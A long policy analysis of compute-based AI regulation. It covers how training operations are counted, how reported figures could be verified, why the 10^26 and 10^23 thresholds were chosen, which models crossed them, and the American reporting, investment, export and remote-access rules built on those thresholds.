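The two positions probably differ because a regulator supervising a company that sells both models can examine the teacher separately, while an export official has to worry about a company that keeps the teacher at home and ships the student abroad. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the export rule and not enforce it, but the Federal Register text remains the most detailed American attempt to define which operations to count.

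Developers can also combine models, for example by averaging their parameters. The Commission adds together the operations used to train each of them. The Frontier Model Forum does the same when the developer then trains the combination as a whole, but it treats a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter as two models. If two merged models began as copies of the same pre-trained model, simply adding their totals would count its pre-training twice. BIS's export rule expressly prevented this by counting each training operation only once.

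A related problem arises when one company fine-tunes another's model. Read literally, the order covered a downloaded model that somebody else had trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, even if the new developer added only an afternoon of training on one machine. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Commission instead treats a company that modifies a model as responsible for the result if, as a guide, the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

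### One model, several totals

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. A company trains a trillion-parameter model on 13.3 trillion tokens, which takes 8.0 × 10^25 operations. It then uses 0.1 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and 1.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The company had abandoned an earlier attempt after 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and that attempt contributed nothing to the finished model.

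Some of the training text came from the company's older, unpublished model, which also has a trillion parameters and took 4.0 × 10^25 operations to train. That model generated 5 trillion tokens. Generating text needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so this took 1.0 × 10^25 operations. The company kept 3 trillion of the tokens and never published them.

| Counting rule | What goes into the total | Total | Over 10^26? |
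|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | The main run | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
| California's SB 53 | The main run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.3 × 10^25 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | The same three stages | 9.3 × 10^25 | No |
| European Commission's guidelines | The same, plus all the text the older model wrote | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |
| BIS's 2025 export rule | The same, plus the older model's own training | 1.43 × 10^26 | Yes |
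| Executive Order 14110 | No rule on stages | 8.0 × 10^25 or more | Unclear |

(The AI Act's own threshold is 10^25, so this model would be far above it by any of these methods. The table applies only the Commission's way of counting.)

The Commission's result depends on whether the rejected text is counted. If the company counted only the 3 trillion tokens it kept, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold. That difference is well within the error the Commission allows. Under BIS's rule, including the older model's training puts the total so far above 10^26 that ordinary estimation errors would probably not bring it below that figure.

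### Who can check the figure

The company knows its own total best because it has its parameter and token counts, records of abandoned runs, and chip logs. Outsiders usually have much less information, since leading developers often keep the size of their models and training data secret. Independent researchers publish estimates, but the results depend on which stages they count. Epoch AI counts pre-training and later training but not the generation of synthetic data, so even with perfect information its estimate for the invented company would be 9.3 × 10^25 operations.

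Federal officials did have legal power to investigate the figures companies reported. In its 2024 Federal Register proposal, BIS cited the Defense Production Act's provisions on inspecting a company's records and premises and taking sworn testimony. The AI Act likewise lets the Commission request information and fine companies. These powers let officials question a figure, but they do not provide an independent measurement to compare it with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that companies reported, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them.

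Cloud companies' billing records could help measure a training run. The companies already record how many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long. Ansari rates this method as usable now. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak would need about 28 million chip-hours to do 10^26 operations, so a customer who rented H100s for far fewer hours can't have reached the threshold on those chips with 16-bit numbers. But one provider's records would miss any computing the customer did with other providers or in its own data center.

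A large bill is harder to interpret. Suppose a company reports 8 × 10^25 operations and its provider's records show 100 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, those hours amount to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The company may have understated its total, abandoned a long run, trained a second model or left its chips idle more than usual. An inspector could narrow down the explanations by comparing the hardware estimate with one based on the model's architecture, but the company would have to supply the number of parameters and tokens.

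Other signals are less precise. Power meters can show that a large cluster is running, but power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. In work that Ansari reviews, software that analyzes patterns of power, network and chip use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their workloads.

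The most direct check would be a counter on the chip. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a company determined to cheat. Tamper-resistant versions would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Because they would count everything each chip did, including repeated calculations and abandoned runs, an inspector would still need the company's records to work out which operations belonged to the model.

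## Why 10^26, and why 10^23 for biological data

Biden's order contains no explanation of either number, and no official appears to have published a calculation behind them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several earlier proposals for compute thresholds. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" as a starting point for governing very advanced AI, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". These proposals may explain why the White House counted operations, but not why it chose 10^26.

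The best public account of the threshold's purpose is in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a Utah broadcaster's copy of the September 2024 AP story. According to AP, the people who wrote such rules saw the number as an imperfect way to separate the best models of the day from a more powerful next generation. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, wrote that 10^26 excluded many models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm, since developers had already tested existing models for highly hazardous capabilities. Wiener was defending his own bill months after Biden signed the order, so his explanation is only indirect evidence of the White House's reasoning.

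### The largest models of October 2023

The estimates fit AP's account. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold. Inflection-2, which the start-up Inflection announced a few weeks later, took 1.0 × 10^25, according to the company. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, took an estimated 5 × 10^25. The GPT-4 and Gemini estimates are rough, but GPT-4 would have reached the threshold only if it took nearly five times as many operations as estimated.

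A threshold of 10^25 would have applied to GPT-4, which was already on sale. The figure of 10^26 was probably chosen mainly because it is the next power of ten. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer who kept to that trend after GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have passed 10^26 only about a year later, in the spring of 2024.

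In fact it took almost a year longer.

### The first models above the line

The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 operations is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the most relevant models. The last figure comes from Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Relative to 10^26 |
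|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.5 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.6 (disputable) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 (speculative) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 9.4 |

Grok-3 likely took more than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI based its estimate on training time, hardware and xAI's public statements, and labels it high-precision. Whether Claude Opus 4 passed 10^26 is much less certain, because Anthropic published no figure and Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

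GPT-4.5 may well have exceeded the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI estimated its training compute from its benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and raising the estimate by that factor would bring it to 1.4 × 10^26 operations. There is also reason to expect an underestimate. The model's results disappointed many people, and the method gives too low a figure for a model that performs poorly for the compute used to train it.

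Two other sources support this. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" after GPT-4. If he meant raw operations, the target was 2.1 × 10^26, ten times GPT-4's estimated compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at roughly $200 million and the cost of training Grok 4 at about $500 million. If both companies got the same amount of computing per dollar, scaling down from Grok 4's compute also gives about 2 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5.

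### Training while the order was in force

Published estimates suggest that no general model available to the public crossed the threshold before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. They don't establish the common claim that no model crossed it, because companies train their models well before releasing them. The duty to report applied to training, including planned training. In September 2024, AP reported that no publicly available model met California's version of the threshold, but that some companies had probably started building one.

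Grok-3 shows how much the distinction matters. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes 100 days as the length of a leading training run, based partly on Grok-3. If xAI finished as late as 28 February 2025, it would have started on 20 November 2024 and, at a steady pace, passed 10^26 operations after 22 days, on 12 December. The pace may not have been steady, since a company can add chips during a run, but to stay under 10^26 until the revocation, xAI would have had to leave more than three-quarters of the work to the last 39 days.

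So at least one training run very probably crossed 10^26 while the order was in force, and GPT-4.5's may have been another. For biological models, the claim is wrong even if limited to released models, because training ESM3, a protein model released in June 2024 and discussed below, took about ten times the biological threshold.

### Forecasts and the count so far

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 operations. A model is notable if, for example, it set a new state of the art or many researchers cited it, and a model and its fine-tuned versions count once. The forecast combined trends in spending, chip prices and the number of models developers release. The median forecast was about 10 models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gave 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030, while an aggressive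 scenario gave 80 and 528.

By December 2026, the known number of models above the threshold was far below 30. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra exceed it, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 may too. The true number is almost certainly higher, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of those are the newest leading models. Including them could conceivably bring the total to 10, but 30 seems less likely.

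The strongest evidence for a low count comes from Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold, since McCandlish said only "most".

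The largest training runs also grew more slowly than the forecast assumed. Epoch AI's median scenario had the compute used in the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would have increased elevenfold from Grok-3 in February 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it is estimated to have doubled.

Epoch AI's explanation is that new methods for training models to reason made the stages after pre-training so much more productive that a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. OpenAI was under pressure to release something quickly, and Epoch AI thinks it therefore focused on post-training a smaller model, GPT-5, instead of one the size of GPT-4.5.

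Chips were also scarce. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 operations would have used about half of them for three months, while customers and researchers needed them too. He expected no new pre-training run of that size until 2027, and GPT-6 Astra was slightly smaller, at 9.4 × 10^26 operations.

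The long-run forecast could still be right. Companies have kept building data centers, and the number of models could rise quickly if they return to larger training runs. But a regulator who had prepared for 30 models by the end of 2026 would probably have overestimated the workload.

### The lower number for biological models

The White House didn't explain the figure of 10^23 either. One likely reason for the lower threshold is that models trained on biological data could do a different kind of harm. In its comments to the government on the order, SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, distinguished AI that makes existing weapons easier to obtain from AI that raises the "ceiling" of harm. A chatbot might help a beginner with a known pathogen, while a biological design tool, which learns from biological data and proposes new proteins or viral parts, might help a skilled group create something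 worse than nature has produced.

The other reason is that biological models take less compute to train. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* covered nearly a hundred of them and found that the leading models mostly took somewhat more than 10^22 operations. The largest took 6 × 10^23. A threshold of 10^26 is more than 150 times higher than that, so it would not have applied to any of them.

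In October 2023, no known model exceeded the 10^26 threshold, but one biological model was already over 10^23 and more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of that threshold.

That model was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained between January and June 2023. It has 100 billion parameters and learned from about a trillion protein tokens, so the usual formula gives

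6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^23

or six times the threshold. It learned from proteins alone, so it plainly used "primarily biological sequence data". But its developers were in China, and an American reporting duty would have been hard to apply to them.

ESM3 is a better test because its developer, EvolutionaryScale, is American. The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train. It learned from the three-dimensional structures and functions of proteins as well as their sequences. Biden's order defines "omics" but not "biological sequence data", so the lower threshold may not have applied to a model trained mostly on structures. It probably did apply to ESM3, because sequences far outnumber structures in its training data.

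The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the revocation, though it must have done much of the training earlier. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 times the threshold. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* explains that Arc removed certain viral sequences from the data to make the model safer. An operation count does not account for this. Perhaps it shouldn't, because the same report warns that anyone can restore a missing ability by fine-tuning if the developer has published the model's parameters.

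### What "primarily" leaves out

The word "primarily" could refer to a share of the data or a share of the computing. For example, a model with 20 billion parameters might read 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text once and 2 trillion tokens of protein data five times. Only a fifth of its distinct data is biological, but 10 trillion of the 18 trillion tokens it processes are, so more than half of its training compute goes to biology. Training takes about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is above the 10^23 threshold for biological data but below the general threshold of 10^26. The developer therefore has to report the model only if "primarily" refers to computing. The wording, "using primarily biological sequence data", fits data slightly better, and Epoch AI read it that way.

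The lower threshold leaves a larger gap for general models. Meta's Galactica, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations, partly on protein and gene databases. Epoch AI concluded that the lower threshold probably did not cover it because most of its data was text.

Epoch AI also considered a general model trained with 10^25 operations on 10 trillion tokens. The roughly 7 billion known protein sequences have an average length of 200, for a total of 1.4 trillion tokens. If a developer included them all, they would make up only 14% of the data. But 14% of 10^25 is 1.4 × 10^24, so training would use more than twice as many operations on proteins as xTrimoPGLM's training did, and the developer would not have to report the model under either threshold.

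The White House could have closed this gap by dropping "primarily" and counting only the operations used on biological data. But a general model trained with 10^25 operations would then reach 10^23 if 1% of its data were biological, and it isn't clear that such a model would contain dangerous biological knowledge.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) instead recommends oversight of two groups of biological models: those that use very large amounts of compute, with 10^26 as an example, and those that use less but learn from especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. In practice the second group would have mattered more, since no biological model has come near 10^26. The proposal also fits Epoch AI's finding, from a 2026 survey of 1,196 biological models, that progress seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute. The drawback is that someone has to decide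 which data are sensitive, and a published list would interest people who want to misuse the data.

### A fixed number or an adjustable one

A fixed threshold applies to more models each year as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. In Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), two models exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. By May 2025, at least 324 probably did, and 10^23 had become an ordinary size for a language model.

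(The biological threshold aged more slowly. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that training compute for biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, which from xTrimoPGLM would have led to about 2 × 10^25 by early 2025. Evo 2 took roughly a ninth of that. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, date the slowdown to after 2021.)

If many training runs came to exceed 10^26 operations, a regulator would need either more staff or a higher threshold. But changing the threshold makes planning harder for companies, because developers plan large runs months ahead and need to know then which duties will apply. If the government lowered the threshold partway through a run, that run could become reportable even though it was exempt at the start.

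The threshold could adjust automatically if it were set as a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 models in 2030 exceed a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run, compared with a cumulative 235 above 10^26. A tenth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is 9.4 × 10^25, so this rule would currently give almost the same threshold as the one Biden chose. But companies keep their compute totals secret, and a developer would need a competitor's figure to work out its own legal position. The threshold would also rise as soon as another company set a new record.

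There is disagreement over whether to raise or lower the thresholds. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold tenfold, to 10^26, and reviewing it periodically. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25, because better algorithms now produce very capable models with less compute. IT之家 reports that McCandlish publicly said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the proposal hard to dismiss as self-serving.

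Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to define, and "thereafter update as needed on a regular basis", the technical conditions for reporting. "As needed" and "on a regular basis" suggest different schedules, but the sensible reading is that Commerce had to review the conditions regularly and change them when there was a reason to. Biden set no date for the first definition, no interval between reviews and no formula. He also didn't limit the Secretary to operation counts. "Technical conditions" is broad enough for Commerce to have added a test of sensitive biological data, for example, or replaced the word "primarily" with a percentage.

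Commerce made little use of this freedom before Trump revoked the order. In September 2024, BIS proposed keeping 10^26, but it never issued a final rule, so the interim figures in the White House text were the only ones that applied.

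## What crossing a threshold obliged a company to do

A company that passed the threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110 had to give the government information. It did not need permission to train, and it could continue regardless of what officials thought of its answers. Other federal measures have used operation counts to impose stricter restrictions, barring Americans from investing in some Chinese developers and requiring a license to send a model abroad.

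| Measure | Operations in training | Trigger | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models, Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Training such a model, or planning to | Report to the Commerce Department | Ended 20 January 2025 |
| Cloud-customer rule, proposed January 2024 | More than 10^26, provisionally | A foreign customer trains such a model on an American cloud | The cloud company reports the customer | Not final when Trump revoked the order behind it |
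| Treasury rule on investment in China | More than 10^23 | An American invests in the model's Chinese developer | Notify the Treasury | In force since January 2025; new regulations due by March 2027 |
| The same Treasury rule | More than 10^25, or 10^24 for biological models | The same | Do not invest | The same |
| Export rule on model weights, January 2025 | 10^26 or more | Sending unpublished weights abroad | Get a license, unless an exception applies | Never enforced; removed 19 November 2026 |

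None of these measures required an American company to get federal approval before training a model on its own machines in the United States. The bans and licenses applied to money going to a Chinese developer, or to model parameters leaving the country. This is probably because of the underlying statutes. Biden's reporting requirement relied on a statutory power to collect information. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President block transactions only where foreigners have an interest in them, and the export control statute covers exports. A President would have struggled to find the power to license domestic training in any of the three statutes.

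The difference also affects the consequences of a counting mistake. A company that overestimates its total under a reporting rule files an unnecessary report, while an investor who makes the same mistake under a ban gives up a legal deal.

### Reports under section 4.2(a)

Biden's executive order required companies to report three kinds of information about dual-use foundation models. They had to describe any current or planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

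The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results on four subjects: helping people outside governments get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. This interim requirement covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had done no testing could truthfully report no results.

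Section 4.2(a) directs the Secretary of Commerce to act, so a company's duty began when the Commerce Department demanded information from it. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau later wrote in the Federal Register that it had collected information through the survey. The public doesn't know what the companies reported, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish such answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defense.

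A year later, BIS's quarterly reporting system was still only a proposal. xAI's training run for Grok-3 very probably passed 10^26 operations in December 2024, while the order was in force. But unless the January survey required updates, it isn't clear that xAI had to tell anyone at the time.

### BIS's proposal for quarterly notices

BIS published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments for a month. The rule would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. BIS defined "company" to include universities and research centers. The wording does not cover a subsidiary incorporated abroad, even if it operates in the United States.

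A covered person would first notify BIS by email, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one, though it could ask for more time to clarify.

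For example, a company planning a large run for September 2025 would have had to notify BIS on 15 April, since that notice covered plans up to 15 October. The proposal did not require BIS's approval, so the company could have started the run in September even if BIS was unhappy with its answers.

A company would have had to keep filing for almost two years after a single large run. After its last notice of a large run or a new cluster, it would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. If the last notice covered the first quarter of 2025, the final confirmation would have been due on 15 January 2027.

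The questions would have covered the three subjects in Biden's order and a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, along with any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS listed the fourth as something section 4.2(a)(i) "mandates", but the order contains only the other three. The addition would have let BIS ask almost anything about a large model's safety.

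The trigger for a notice, like the interim threshold in Biden's order, didn't mention dual-use foundation models, although BIS wrote that it intended the requirements to apply to them. Companies that crossed the lower threshold for biological models were to get a separate survey.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". That range is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier, though BIS may have been protecting confidential answers. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work, which is little for a company that can afford 10^26 operations.

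BIS asked for comments on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the answers, and whether the thresholds were right. Storage mattered because BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", and a government file on where the leading models are and how their owners protect them would be very useful to a spy. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* to using computing power to decide who reports. BIS left the thresholds open to change by promising to update the technical conditions.

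### Does the Defense Production Act allow this?

Critics of Biden's order, including Republican politicians and industry groups, argued that it stretched the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure military supplies, to regulate a commercial technology in peacetime.

In its proposal, BIS answered by citing the Act, which lets the President obtain reports and records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he finds necessary or appropriate to administer it. This power specifically covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, which the Act defines to include homeland security. BIS already used this power to survey whole industries about their staff, finances, supply chains and research.

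BIS also argued that large AI models belonged in such a study. It said manufacturers already used AI to make aircraft and tanks more maneuverable and accurate, to remove noise from satellite and radar signals, and to respond faster to cyberattacks. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve these products further. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build the models, whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS added that defense companies had to prepare for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons.

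There are two good objections to justifying these reports as a study of industrial capacity. First, nearly every industry sells something to the military, so the same reasoning would support quarterly reports from makers of trucks, batteries or painkillers. Second, the demands don't look much like such a study. A study normally ends, while these reports would have continued for as long as a company trained large models. And a test of whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a biological weapon mainly measures danger to the public, and gives the Pentagon little information about whether it can buy enough good software.

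The government had the better argument on the basic demand. The Act largely lets the President decide whether information is needed, and a survey of who is building large models, and with what computers, resembles surveys BIS already did in other industries. The safety tests were harder to justify. BIS could correctly say that any buyer wants to know how a product fails, but that explains the questions about reliability much better than the ones about biological weapons. For those, BIS had to rely on its argument about preparing for adversaries, which would justify collecting information on almost any dangerous technology.

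Trump revoked the order before a court had settled the matter. The revocation left the Act unchanged, so a later President could make the same demand and face the same dispute. This part of the Act gives the President no power to forbid training, though some opponents also saw reporting as a first step toward prohibition.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The legal basis for the duties on cloud companies was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to Biden's letter to the Speaker of the House, released by the White House. The worry was that a foreign hacker could rent the computers needed to train a model instead of buying chips.

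BIS published its proposed rule, which combined requirements from two executive orders, in the Federal Register on 29 January 2024. Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, had called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden's order added the reports on AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, who rent American computing capacity and sell it on. The identity records were to include a customer's name and address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account.

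Under the proposal, a cloud company that knew or had reason to know that a foreign customer was training a covered model would have 15 days to report it. The report would include the estimated number of operations and the expected dates of the training run. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately rather than put 10^26 in the proposed regulation. Until the Secretary set those conditions, the provisional test in Biden's order applied.

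This put the duty on a company that wasn't doing the training. A cloud company would often have had to guess the operation count from its billing records, without knowing the number of parameters or tokens, or even whether the customer was training a model. The provisional test also required a cluster in a single data center, so a customer who split a run between two sites could have exceeded 10^26 operations without meeting the test.

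American companies would also have had to stop supplying any foreign reseller that refused to report its own customers' training runs. Biden allowed the Secretary to exempt providers from the separate rules on resellers' identity checks, for instance if a reseller followed good security practices.

BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training. The identity checks still had a basis in Trump's 2021 order.

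### American investment in Chinese developers

In August 2023, almost three months before his AI order, Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. Like the AI order, it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Treasury Department's final rule under the order took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers investments in companies connected to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau.

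Treasury used three operation counts. An American may not make a covered investment in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations. For a system trained primarily on biological sequence data, the limit is 10^24. If the system took more than 10^23 operations but isn't over the relevant limit, the American may invest but has to notify Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. (Some systems are covered whatever their size, such as those meant for military or mass-surveillance use.)

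DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. If it were its developer's largest model, an American could have invested in the company and notified Treasury afterwards, judging by operation counts alone. The same goes for BioMap, whose protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B took six times Biden's biological threshold but stayed under Treasury's, which is ten times higher than Biden's.

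For general models, Treasury's ban starts at a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold, even though a ban is a much heavier burden than a report. The lower threshold makes sense because Biden's officials wanted early notice of models more powerful than any then on sale, while Treasury wanted to keep American money and expertise away from Chinese companies that were still catching up.

The count is also harder to establish here, because the investor has to find out how many operations someone else used. Treasury expects a reasonable and diligent inquiry, but a Chinese start-up looking for money has a reason to give a low figure. The investor also has to deal with the uncertainties about fine-tuning, synthetic data and distillation, which can determine whether a deal is legal when the count is near 10^25.

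Congress gave the program its own statute in December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act adds countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, and technologies such as hypersonic weapons. It gives Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. Treasury's existing operation counts apply until those regulations replace them.

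### Licenses to export model weights

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required companies to get permission to export the parameters of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It placed these parameters in a new export category, 4E091. The rule was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 a few days later didn't affect it.

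The rule required a license to send such parameters to any country. BIS would presume approval for the United Kingdom, Japan, Taiwan and 15 other destinations, and presume denial everywhere else. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those 18 destinations could use an exception to the license requirement, which also let them keep parameters in most other countries if they followed specified security measures. The exception did not cover China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

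BIS chose to control the parameters because they are the part of a model a thief would want. They are expensive to train, but anyone who gets a copy can send it anywhere immediately. The rule placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used a model over the internet while its parameters stayed on the developer's machines.

Published parameters were exempt. A company could therefore post a model's parameters online without a license, but it needed one to send them privately to a customer in India, and applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS exempted published parameters because no published model was known to have passed 10^26 operations, the best published models were weaker than the best private ones, and small companies and safety researchers relied heavily on published models. It promised to keep monitoring the risks. The exemption was sensible on those facts, though it would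 have become hard to defend if somebody had published a leading model.

Private models no more capable than the best published one were also exempt from the control, since no one would have reason to steal them. Officials would determine how many operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to equal the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If that number was 3 × 10^26, a private model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations needed no license. BIS added that the number should not fall when training methods improved. The threshold could therefore rise above 10^26 over time, by an amount that depended on benchmark results.

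BIS also allowed companies to fine-tune a published model and keep the result private, up to a limit on additional operations. The explanatory part of the rule sets that limit at 2 × 10^25, or 25% of the number just described if that is higher. The regulation itself has 2.5 × 10^25 in place of 2 × 10^25. The regulation's figure is legally binding, and the lower one is probably a slip, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of 10^26.

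Nobody had to apply for one of these licenses. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still described a policy of non-enforcement in guidance dated 31 May 2026. BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

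### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS removed the category in a new rule about Chinese companies that use advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import the chips could therefore rent them in a third country. BIS wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

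Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centers that already provided such computing power have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or risk losing access to future exports.

The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which measures the capacity of chips rather than the number of operations they perform. BIS uses the same measure in its chip controls and calculates it by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. The total includes all the chips serving those customers in one data center, or in several that work together as one. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

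A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of the leading developers. At 40% utilization, it would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the new rule applies to customers who could not in practice have reached Biden's threshold. The total doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips or what for, although BIS made an exception for some commercial recommender systems (software that picks which products or videos to show people). A Chinese company running weather simulations on 1,000 H100s is over the threshold even if it never trains a model.

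## Operations per second: computing clusters and the older limits on supercomputers

Biden's order required reports on large computing clusters as well as models. The threshold for clusters was a speed, in operations per second, so it resembled the US limits on supercomputer exports in the 1990s. Those limits are the best available evidence of what happens to a rule that counts operations on ordinary computers.

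### The test for a cluster

The interim test in the White House text set three conditions for a computing cluster. Its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", they had to be "transitively" connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and the cluster had to have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

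"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them, even if no cable runs directly between them. Without that word the test would have covered almost nothing, since directly linking every pair in a group of 10,000 machines would take about 50 million cables. Network speed matters because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so a building full of computers on a slow network is of little use for training one large model.

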